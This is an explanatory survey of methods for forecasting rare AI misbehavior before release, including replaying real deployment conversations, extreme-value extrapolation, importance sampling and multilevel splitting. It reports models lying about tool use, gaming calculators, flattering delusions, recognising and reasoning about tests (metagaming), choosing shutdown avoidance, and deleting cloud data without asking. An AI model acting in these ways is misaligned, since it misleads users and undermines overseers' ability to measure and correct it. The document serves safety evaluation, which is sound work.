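The judge was GPT-5 Thinking, and the list had 20 categories. Eleven covered forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine covered dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to be working in the background.

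The data came from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, made up of roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. The study used GPT-5 only as a starting point, so it has 60 forecasts, covering the other three models in 20 categories.

The tester needs no importance weights, because the old model's traffic stands in for the deployment distribution. The drawback is that rare behaviors require many replays. In the invented example, delusional sycophancy occurred in 2.9 of every 100,000 deployment conversations. Replaying 300 real conversations would turn up a case less than 1% of the time, and replaying 200,000 would turn up about six.

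The study's closest category to that example, mental health, covers replies that mirror, reinforce or escalate delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 3.1 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 5.2. If the forecast came from about 200,000 replies, it was based on roughly six flags. That count is compatible with any rate from 1.1 to 6.5 per 100,000, so chance alone could explain the miss.

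### Simulation against "same as the last model"

The study measures error by dividing the larger of the forecast and the real rate by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both off by a factor of 2. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5×.

The 60 forecasts have a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will correlate strongly with the real rates. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's real rates.

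Repeating the last model's rates costs almost nothing, so a simulation has to beat it to be worth running. These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of simulation | Error of "same as GPT-5.2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
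| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The simulation predicted the tripling in lies about tools, which a developer relying on the last model's rates would have missed. But it also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly vanish, when the rate actually tripled. Across all 20 categories, the median error was about 1.5× for both the simulation and the last model's rates. The simulation was closer in 11 categories but did slightly worse on the overall score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance.

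Williams and colleagues put more emphasis on the 11 categories whose real rate changed by at least 1.5×. The simulation was closer than the "same as the last model" forecast in eight of these, but in only three of the other nine. Splitting the categories this way favors the simulation, because the error of "same as the last model" is exactly the size of the change and so is largest in the categories that changed most. A developer also can't know before release which categories those will be.

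The developer does know the forecast. For nine forbidden-content categories, the study gives simulated rates for the old and new models at each of three releases, for a total of 27 comparisons. The simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5× in 12 of them. Of those 12, it had the direction right in 10, and the real rate changed by at least 1.5× in seven. The forecasts are useful as an early warning, though some of the warnings will be false.

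### Simulation against difficult prompts

The test rates given earlier for GPT-5.4 come from Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult real prompts that OpenAI runs before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these prompts are "not representative of average production traffic." The size of the gap varies a great deal by category:

| GPT-5.4 | Failure rate on difficult prompts | Real rate per 100,000 replies | Test rate ÷ real rate |
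|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

No single factor would convert test rates into real ones, so Williams and colleagues fitted a separate line for each category. Each line related the test rates of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to their real rates, on logarithmic scales. They then used the lines to forecast GPT-5.4's real rates from its test rates.

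A line through three points is a weak basis for a forecast, especially when a test has no failures. The line predicted 0.7 cases of non-violent wrongdoing per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. For extremism, it predicted 0.1 and the real rate was 4.6. Across the nine categories, the median error was 1.9× for the difficult prompts and 1.5× for the simulation, which was more accurate in six of them.

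The two methods differ more in predicting the direction of change. The real rate changed by at least 1.5× in 13 of the 27 comparisons. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these and the difficult prompts in 7. However, three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model failed any test prompt. The test therefore predicted no change, which the study counts as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7. Both methods predicted a fall in sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but it rose. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

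### Registration and corrections

A forecaster who has seen the outcome can adjust the forecast or the scoring, even unintentionally. To guard against this, Williams and colleagues preregistered the GPT-5.4 study, filing their forecasts, hypotheses and scoring method in a public registry before they looked at the real rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had no such protection because the real rates already existed.

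The team first registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, which they say was before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates, which cover days 7 to 21 after release, until April 21, so they made the April forecasts without knowing the outcome.

The new forecasts weren't better in every category. GPT-5.4's March 5 system card estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. The April forecast was 36.5 per 100,000, further from the actual rate of 63.4.

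For the formal comparison, the study scores each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count and averages the scores over the categories. If neither method were better, the difference in score for each category would be equally likely to favor either method. With nine categories, there are 512 ways to choose which method each difference favors, and the p-value is the share of them at least as favorable to the simulation as the real result.

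| Version | Closer than "same as the last model" | p-value | Closer than difficult prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The last row differs from the April one because Williams and colleagues found two mistakes after seeing the outcome. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the "same as the last model" forecast look much worse than it was. They had also made a coding error in the forecasts from difficult prompts. Both corrections weakened the case for their method, and they say the final 0.047 does not count as confirmation.

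Common categories strongly influence this score, so the comparison between the simulation and "same as the last model" depends heavily on three of the 20 categories. The simulation did worse on fabricated facts by about as much as it did better on lies about tools. Most of its net deficit came from calculator hacking, and without that category the two methods would score almost the same.

The study also checks forecasts of how often a judge flags replies, not how often the AI misbehaves, because the same judge graded replies before and after release. Consistent false alarms would appear in both the forecast and measured rates, making them agree. For mental health, a false-alarm rate of 0.005% could account for nearly all of the 5.2 per 100,000.

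### Why the largest errors came from the environment

A forecast can be wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. In the terms of the previous section, the old conversations give the wrong d(s), and a poor environment gives the wrong p(s). Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own real conversations, in addition to those from GPT-5.2's:

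forecast ÷ real rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes ÷ rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes) × (rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes ÷ real rate).

The first two rates in this formula come from the same simulation, so their ratio measures only the effect of the conversations. The last ratio compares simulated and real replies in the same traffic, so it measures the effect of the environment. The two effects can offset each other. For example, if older conversations raise the rate by half and the environment halves it, the forecast is 75% of the real rate.

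The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed.

This is encouraging for the method, since engineers can improve an environment but can't know in advance what users will ask. It is weaker evidence that old conversations are a reliable guide in general, because the GPT-5.2 prefixes were only a few months old and came from the same product. Even so, misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. Williams and colleagues now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

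Agents are harder to test because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and online services. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses, as Bloom's auditor does. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to online services.

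Researchers tested this method on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given the company's coding agent, Codex. For each task, a second model had to pick the real continuation over a simulated one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra material and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Misbehavior rates in the simulated tasks also roughly matched the real ones. The Bloom developer's auditor invents files without any of this material, which puts it closer to the 11.6% case.

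### Evaluation awareness

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for the model to tell that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about tests of OpenAI's models, describes a training run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2% at an early stage to 20.6% later.

Williams and colleagues measured awareness in three ways, with GPT-5.2 as both the target model and the detector. They asked a fresh copy of the model to classify each transcript as a test or real use. They also searched the target model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming," or reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the answer.

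| Transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

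The detector recognized nearly every ordinary test, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. It classified real and simulated traffic as tests about equally often. Many of its mistakes on real traffic involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model can be able to recognize a test without thinking about it while working. The detector classified essentially all the coding and mathematics transcripts as tests, but GPT-5.2's own reasoning never mentioned an alignment test in them. The 26.80% figure for scheming is also a poor summary of the 15 sets of scenarios behind it. One set, about sabotaging safety tests, supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts and had a rate of 43.68%, while eight of the other 14 had a rate of zero.

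These figures also do not show how much awareness of being tested changes the results. A monitoring model that read GPT-5.2's reasoning rated the average influence of metagaming on GPT-5.2's decisions at 50.5 out of 100 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real traffic. Those ratings are the monitoring model's opinion, and a tester would have to remove the signs of a test and rerun the scenario to measure the effect directly.

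Real and simulated traffic could still differ in rare situations despite their similar averages. Misbehavior occurs in a tiny share of conversations, and a model could easily recognize the simulation in those without noticeably changing an average of 5%. The risk is greatest where the simulated environment is least faithful, as it was for calculator hacking. The comparison also did not include Bloom or Petri, so it does not measure how often a model would recognize the developer's 300 scenarios.

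### WildChat as a public stand-in

Millions of recent conversations are available only to companies with popular products, not to academics, governments or most safety organizations. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to publication. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions based on WildChat of which of two models would misbehave less in a given category were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

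Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and 19 categories. They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this precise can distinguish a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not show whether a new model misbehaves twice as often as the old one.

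WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large in six categories related to agents, including lying about tools and claiming unfinished work was complete, as in the other categories. Most of the conversations are short. About 67% of those in the sample had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. The data also predate most use of chatbots as agents, so they contain few of the situations in which these failures arise.

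Companies rarely publish their models' full reasoning, so an outside tester's judge has to infer from the reply alone whether a model knew it was misleading the user. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for the dishonesty categories from 3.6× to 4.0×, and the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They had each model reply to 10,000 prompts and asked GPT-5.4 whether anything in each reply was misaligned, without defining the word. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. The agreement is surprising because Petri's auditor invents extreme situations, while WildChat consists largely of everyday requests.

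The agreement might mean that everyday conversations reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also consider an explanation less favorable to Petri, that its overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts or poor judgment about what to refuse. They don't know which is right. They also worry that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI models. Repeating the comparison with o3 as the judge gave almost the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this does little to rule out bias.

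An outside group can repeat the WildChat replays with any publicly available model, but it can't check the resulting forecasts because only the company that runs the model can measure the real rates.

### Forecasts since the study

OpenAI's next chance to test whether its forecasting method still worked came with GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI couldn't fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the real rates because it had changed the simulation too much in between. OpenAI did replay GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, which measures the error from the environment alone. The median error was 1.2× for forbidden content and 1.5× for misaligned behavior, and several of the errors for misaligned behavior were too large to be chance.

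For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared the simulation with a simulation of GPT-5.5 rather than with real traffic. If the simulated environment halves the rate for both models, the ratio between them is still correct. OpenAI forecast that Sol would produce about 40% fewer bad replies in the mental health category than GPT-5.5 and about 40% more forbidden sexual content. It tested each category at a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so one or two of the reported changes could be due to chance. The simulation also contained no calculator hacking. Because an earlier forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, this result is reassuring only if the new environment reproduces the behavior in models known to have it.

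The results for agents are more encouraging. A simulation of coding work inside OpenAI predicted that Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored Sol's real internal use. The check isn't entirely independent, since some of the replayed tasks came from internal use of a nearly finished version of Sol. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks.

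### New uses and very rare failures

Old conversations can't show how people will use an ability that the old model lacked. If a new model can control a user's computer, for example, no earlier prefix contains a request to do so, and the forecast doesn't cover those requests. Williams and colleagues studied GPT-5 releases that were fairly similar to one another, and they caution that their results don't show the method would work after a sudden change of this kind.

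The simulation also replaces only one reply in each conversation, and the earlier replies still come from the old model. It would probably miss a new model's tendency to draw a user slowly into a delusion over twenty turns. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those trials covered all conversations, and a gradual failure in a few of them would hardly affect the average.

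Dishonesty is harder to forecast if a model stops revealing its intentions in its reasoning. The judge would then miss the same cases before and after release, so the forecast could look accurate even though both the predicted and measured rates were too low.

The method can only estimate the rate of a behavior that appears in the sample. OpenAI puts the lowest rate it could measure in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. Observing ten cases of a failure that occurs once in ten million replies would take about 100 million replays, more than 70 times the number of conversations in the study.

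## Estimating rates too low to observe directly

To estimate a rate so low that the judge flags no rollouts, a developer needs to know more about each rollout than whether it was flagged. A prompt that produced a good reply may still have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a bad one. A language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of one) it writes, so the developer can sometimes work out that chance.

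Methods that study the replies to a single prompt can estimate the failure rate of a model like B, whose failures are spread evenly over all scenarios. They are nearly useless for a model like A, which fails on only a few prompts, because they don't help find those prompts.

### Extending a line through the worst queries

Jones and colleagues, who defined the three risk measures introduced earlier, forecast how likely the worst query will be to cause a failure among far more queries than they test. The method has five steps:

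1. Measure the failure probability p of each test query, usually for a few hundred queries.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The double logarithm spreads out tiny probabilities, so that one in a million scores −2.63, one in 10,000 scores −2.22 and 50% scores 0.37.
3. Rank the scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, a share of 1 in 1,000 scores as high as the top query, 2 in 1,000 score as high as the next one, and so on.
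4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: ln(share of queries scoring ψ or more) = aψ + b.
5. Among n queries, the worst one should lie near the top 1/n of the distribution. Setting the share to 1/n gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns the score back into a probability.

(The published formula in step 5 has a minus sign before b, but the line above it in the paper implies a plus.)

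The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random draws follows one of three families of distributions. If the largest score follows the Gumbel family, the logarithm in step 4 falls in a straight line once the scores are high enough. Jones and colleagues assume it does, partly by analogy with the regular way a model's training error falls as computing power grows.

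Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the fitted line gives the top 1% of queries a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third in size, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold increase in queries. If the line is straight, each further tenfold increase shrinks the exponent by a third of its remaining size.

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its failure probability |
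|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 10⁻⁶, or 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 10⁻⁴, or 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | −1.00 | 6.5% |

Running each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have produced no failures, but the forecast is that 100,000 queries will include one that fails in about 1 of every 60 runs.

Small differences in the test results produce larger differences in the forecast. If the measured rate for the top 0.1% had been 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 5%. At 1 in 32,000, it would be 0.3%. The formula also sets no limit below 100%, so any sloping line forecasts that some query will eventually fail almost every time. That would be wrong for a model that never fails more than, say, 1% of the time on any query.

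### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, a Claude model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues divided these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They then forecast the worst query in each deployment set. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250.

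The line's forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, but 72% were within a factor of ten of the truth. The other 28% must therefore have missed by at least 3.4 orders on average, a factor of about 2,500. Larger tests reduced the average error, which for deployment sets of 10,000 fell from 2.2 orders with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The line underestimated the worst query's failure probability 34% of the time, and the bell curve 72% of the time. The line was better at forecasting behavior frequency, the share of queries above a chosen failure probability. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 6 on average, even though Jones and colleagues made them only when almost no test query had crossed the threshold. The bell curve's forecasts were off by a factor of several thousand.

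Most of these failure probabilities were for one fixed harmful sentence per substance, a probability that can be computed from the model's token probabilities in a single pass. Because a harmful reply can take many other forms, Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries and searching them for a telltale keyword. The average error fell to a factor of 1.5, but a hundred replies are too few to measure a probability much below 1%, so this check covers only queries that fail fairly often.

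They also forecast choices that no attacker was trying to provoke. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts. Forecasts for the worst system prompt on a single question were off by only about 15%, but forecasts of how many prompts would lead the model to make the misaligned choice were off by a factor of 11.

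Attackers who adapt to a model's answers would violate the forecasts' assumption that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The deployment sets were also at most a thousand times larger than the test sets. Jones and colleagues expect the linear trend to hold for billions of queries, but checking this would require running that many.

The developer with three flags in 300 rollouts couldn't fit the line. The fit needs ten scenarios with a failure probability above zero, because a probability of zero has a score of minus infinity. Three flags give at most three such scenarios. Delusional sycophancy also has no fixed sentence whose probability the developer could look up.

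### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling can estimate the missing probabilities. The developer samples replies from a variant of the target model that misbehaves much more often, then multiplies each result by an importance weight, which is the target's probability of writing that reply divided by the variant's. The developer can calculate these weights exactly from the two models' token probabilities, but could only guess the earlier weights for situations.

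For one prompt, let P(x) be the probability that the target model writes reply x, V(x) the probability that the variant does, and h(x) equal 1 if the reply is a failure and 0 if not. Then

failure probability = Σ P(x) × h(x) = Σ V(x) × [P(x) ÷ V(x)] × h(x).

The last expression is an average over the variant's replies, so the developer estimates it by sampling k replies from the variant, adding up the weights P(x) ÷ V(x) of the failures, and dividing by k.

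Suppose the target fails in 1 reply in 10,000, the variant fails in half of its replies, and the variant is 5,000 times as likely as the target to produce any given failing reply. Each failure then has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. A sample of 1,000 replies from the variant contains about 500 failures, so the estimated rate is 500 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 3% of its value. A sample of 1,000 replies from the target would contain no failures 90% of the time, and reaching the same precision would take about 10 million replies.

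The calculation goes wrong if the variant fails in different ways from the target. Suppose half of the target's failures are blatant and half are subtle, and the variant has become much more likely to produce only the blatant ones:

| Kind of failure | Rate in the target | Rate in the variant | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 5 in 100,000 | 50% | 0.0001 |
| Subtle | 5 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 |

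With 1,000 replies from the variant, there is a 99% chance of seeing no subtle failures, in which case the estimate is about 5 in 100,000, half the true rate. In the other 1% of cases, a single subtle failure adds 5 ÷ 1,000 to the estimate, raising it to about 0.5%, 50 times the true rate. Over many repetitions the estimates average out to the true rate, but hardly any of them are close to it.

In the 99% of cases where the estimate is too low, the sample shows no sign of the error. All of the roughly 500 observed weights are equal, so the usual formula gives a standard error of 3% around an estimate that is half the true rate. If the variant could never produce the subtle kind of failure, no amount of sampling would fix the estimate. Mixing some of the original model into the variant makes those failures possible to sample, though they may still be too rare to appear.

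*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains that long replies are more likely to have large weights, because a reply's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the target is 2% more likely than the variant to choose each token of a 500-token reply, the weight is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000.

### Ten thousand replies to one request

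Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on language models. They first examined how much a single try per request misses. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models, without trying to get around the models' safety training, and had a judge score the replies.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
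| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single try used the model's most likely token at every step, while the 10,000 tries were random samples, so the columns differ in more than the number of tries. The last column counts a request if any of its tries got a harmful answer, so it includes requests that would almost never get one on a single try.

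Sampling so many replies also gives the judge many chances to err. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would mark 63% of requests as failures even if every reply were harmless. But for 82% of the requests put to Olmo-3-7B, it flagged none of the 10,000 replies, so false alarms could explain Llama's 74% only if the judge erred much more often on Llama's replies.

Angell and colleagues then estimated each request's failure probability from 1,000 replies by a less safe variant and compared it with the share of harmful replies among the target's 10,000. The two figures generally agreed, and importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. Five hundred samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, each tested on 20 ordinary but leading questions. The reduction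 in samples was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer than made-up facts.

The reference figures limit what this comparison can confirm. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a reference of 10,000 replies contains about ten failures, and the 95% interval runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. At 1 in 10,000, a reference of that size contains no failures 37% of the time, and Angell and colleagues left out requests whose reference contained no failures. The agreement is therefore good evidence for rates of about 1 in 1,000 and above, and weaker evidence below that. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to check by ordinary sampling.

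### The same request in other words

A failure probability applies only to the exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective, and the estimated probabilities often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the most harmful rewording raised Phi-4's estimated rate from about one in a million to 19%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.02% to 45%. These are the worst of 25 attempts, so a typical rewording changes the rate less. But when Angell and colleagues sampled ordinary replies to the worst rewordings, harmful ones appeared about as often as the estimates implied.

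In the Bloom experiments described earlier, variants of a scenario scored much like reruns of it. Those results came from scores across the whole scale, mostly for fairly common behaviors. Wording may matter far more for rare behaviors. If so, a developer who precisely measures one version of each scenario still knows little about the other versions.

Suppose one scenario in 1,000 has a 10% failure probability and the rest have a one-in-a-million probability. The average failure rate across scenarios is then about 1 in 10,000, almost all of it from the bad scenarios. A developer who picks 300 scenarios at random and uses importance sampling to estimate the failure probability of each has a 74% chance of picking no bad ones. The developer would then report a rate of one in a million, which is a hundred times too low, with a narrow confidence interval for each scenario.

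Combining the two approaches can help. Angell and colleagues used their estimated failure probabilities for 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest failure probability in the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but the task was easy because the unseen set was only a little over twice the size of the test set, and both contained rewordings of the same requests.

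### Larger savings on smaller models

Yang and colleagues were able to study rarer events by choosing ones whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as whether certain tokens appear in the text. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. For token events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the work of preparing the variant.

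With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the error for these rare events stayed within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated runs. That is precise enough to distinguish a rate of one in 10 million from one in a billion, but not to show that a model's failure rate has halved. Estimating a rate of one in 100 million within ±50% takes about 1.6 billion ordinary samples, which would be expected to contain 16 failures. An 800-fold reduction would still leave about 2 million samples.

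Another approach uses the variant without calculating weights. The tester blends the target and the variant in different proportions and measures the failure rate in blends where failures are common. The logarithm of the rate tends to fall in a straight line as the share of the target grows, so the tester extends that line to estimate the rate for the unblended target. On Qwen 3 4B, this method matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts at telling requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never answered. That result measures how well the method sorts requests, and its estimates of individual rates could be less accurate. The straight line is only an observed pattern. Like the weighted estimate, this one misses subtle failures if the variant produces mostly blatant ones.

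### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Multilevel splitting needs no variant. It treats a severe failure as the last of several thresholds, so that a reply has to pass a score of 3 before it can pass 5 and then 7. With thresholds L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ, where Lₖ is the failure itself,

P(score ≥ Lₖ) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ given score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ Lₖ given score ≥ Lₖ₋₁).

The tester can treat a one-in-a-million failure as six steps with a one-in-ten chance each. At each step, the tester keeps the highest-scoring tenth of 1,000 samples and makes small random changes to them to produce a new set that scores above the same cutoff. If the samples in each step were independent, 6,000 of them would estimate the rate with a relative standard error of about 23%. Ordinary sampling would need about 18 million samples to match that. In practice, new samples resemble the ones they came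 from, so the error is larger.

Eshra and colleagues apply splitting to prompts, using the artificial prompt distribution described earlier. They sent 1,000 prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, and the longest tenth of replies had at least 878 tokens. They then used new prompts similar to the ones that produced those replies, which raised the cutoff for the longest tenth to 1,719 tokens, and the next round raised it to 8,118. About a third of the replies in the final set reached 20,000 tokens, the length that counted as a failure. The estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000, from 3,700 prompts. The same number of ordinary prompts would have produced about one failure.

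For GPT-5.4, splitting gave an estimate of 1.3% from 1,900 prompts. Ordinary sampling would have found about 25 cases in that many prompts, so splitting was hardly necessary. Eshra and colleagues also sampled directly in four setups, and in each one the average of five splitting runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower rates, although more splitting steps could reach those rates.

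Splitting needs a score that rises gradually toward the failure. Reply length rises this way, but Bloom's judge probably gave most of the developer's 300 rollouts the lowest score, 1. If the cutoff for the top tenth were also 1, the first threshold would exclude nothing. Eshra and colleagues warn that such ties can bias their estimates. Yang and colleagues raise a related objection, that many agent failures either happen or don't. For example, it is hard to score how close an agent came to deleting data.

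Other work uses a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to measure how close it is to a failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025) introduced the task of estimating how often random inputs make a particular rare token the model's most likely next token. It compared importance sampling over inputs with extrapolation from activations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to the same task, on models with one, two and four layers and probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion.

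Parulekar and Liu found that the best method depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. When the two were about equally bad, splitting beat the strongest competing method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were much worse, the competing method could do better because it tended to guess high. They also note that common error measures break down when a method returns exactly zero, as often happens in this work, and propose one that stays finite. A developer who compares methods for a safety report should therefore decide how heavily to weigh underestimates before looking at the results.

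### Splitting replies as the model writes them

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause generation every few tokens and group the partial replies to a single prompt by how likely each looks to end badly. They then copy some replies from the worrying groups and drop some from the harmless ones.

Suppose 100 partial replies each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look worrying. The tester replaces those two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each, and thins the other 98 to 50 that share 0.98, or 0.0196 each. If five of the worrying copies end in failure, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%. The estimate is correct on average however the tester groups the replies, but one failure among the harmless-looking replies would add 0.0196 and raise it to about 2.2%.

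Good groups are therefore essential. Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories, with a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries. Grouping by the toxicity score alone did worse than ordinary sampling, because the first few tokens of a story rarely reveal how it will end. Grouping by the model's internal activations early in the story and by the score later was, at best, about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

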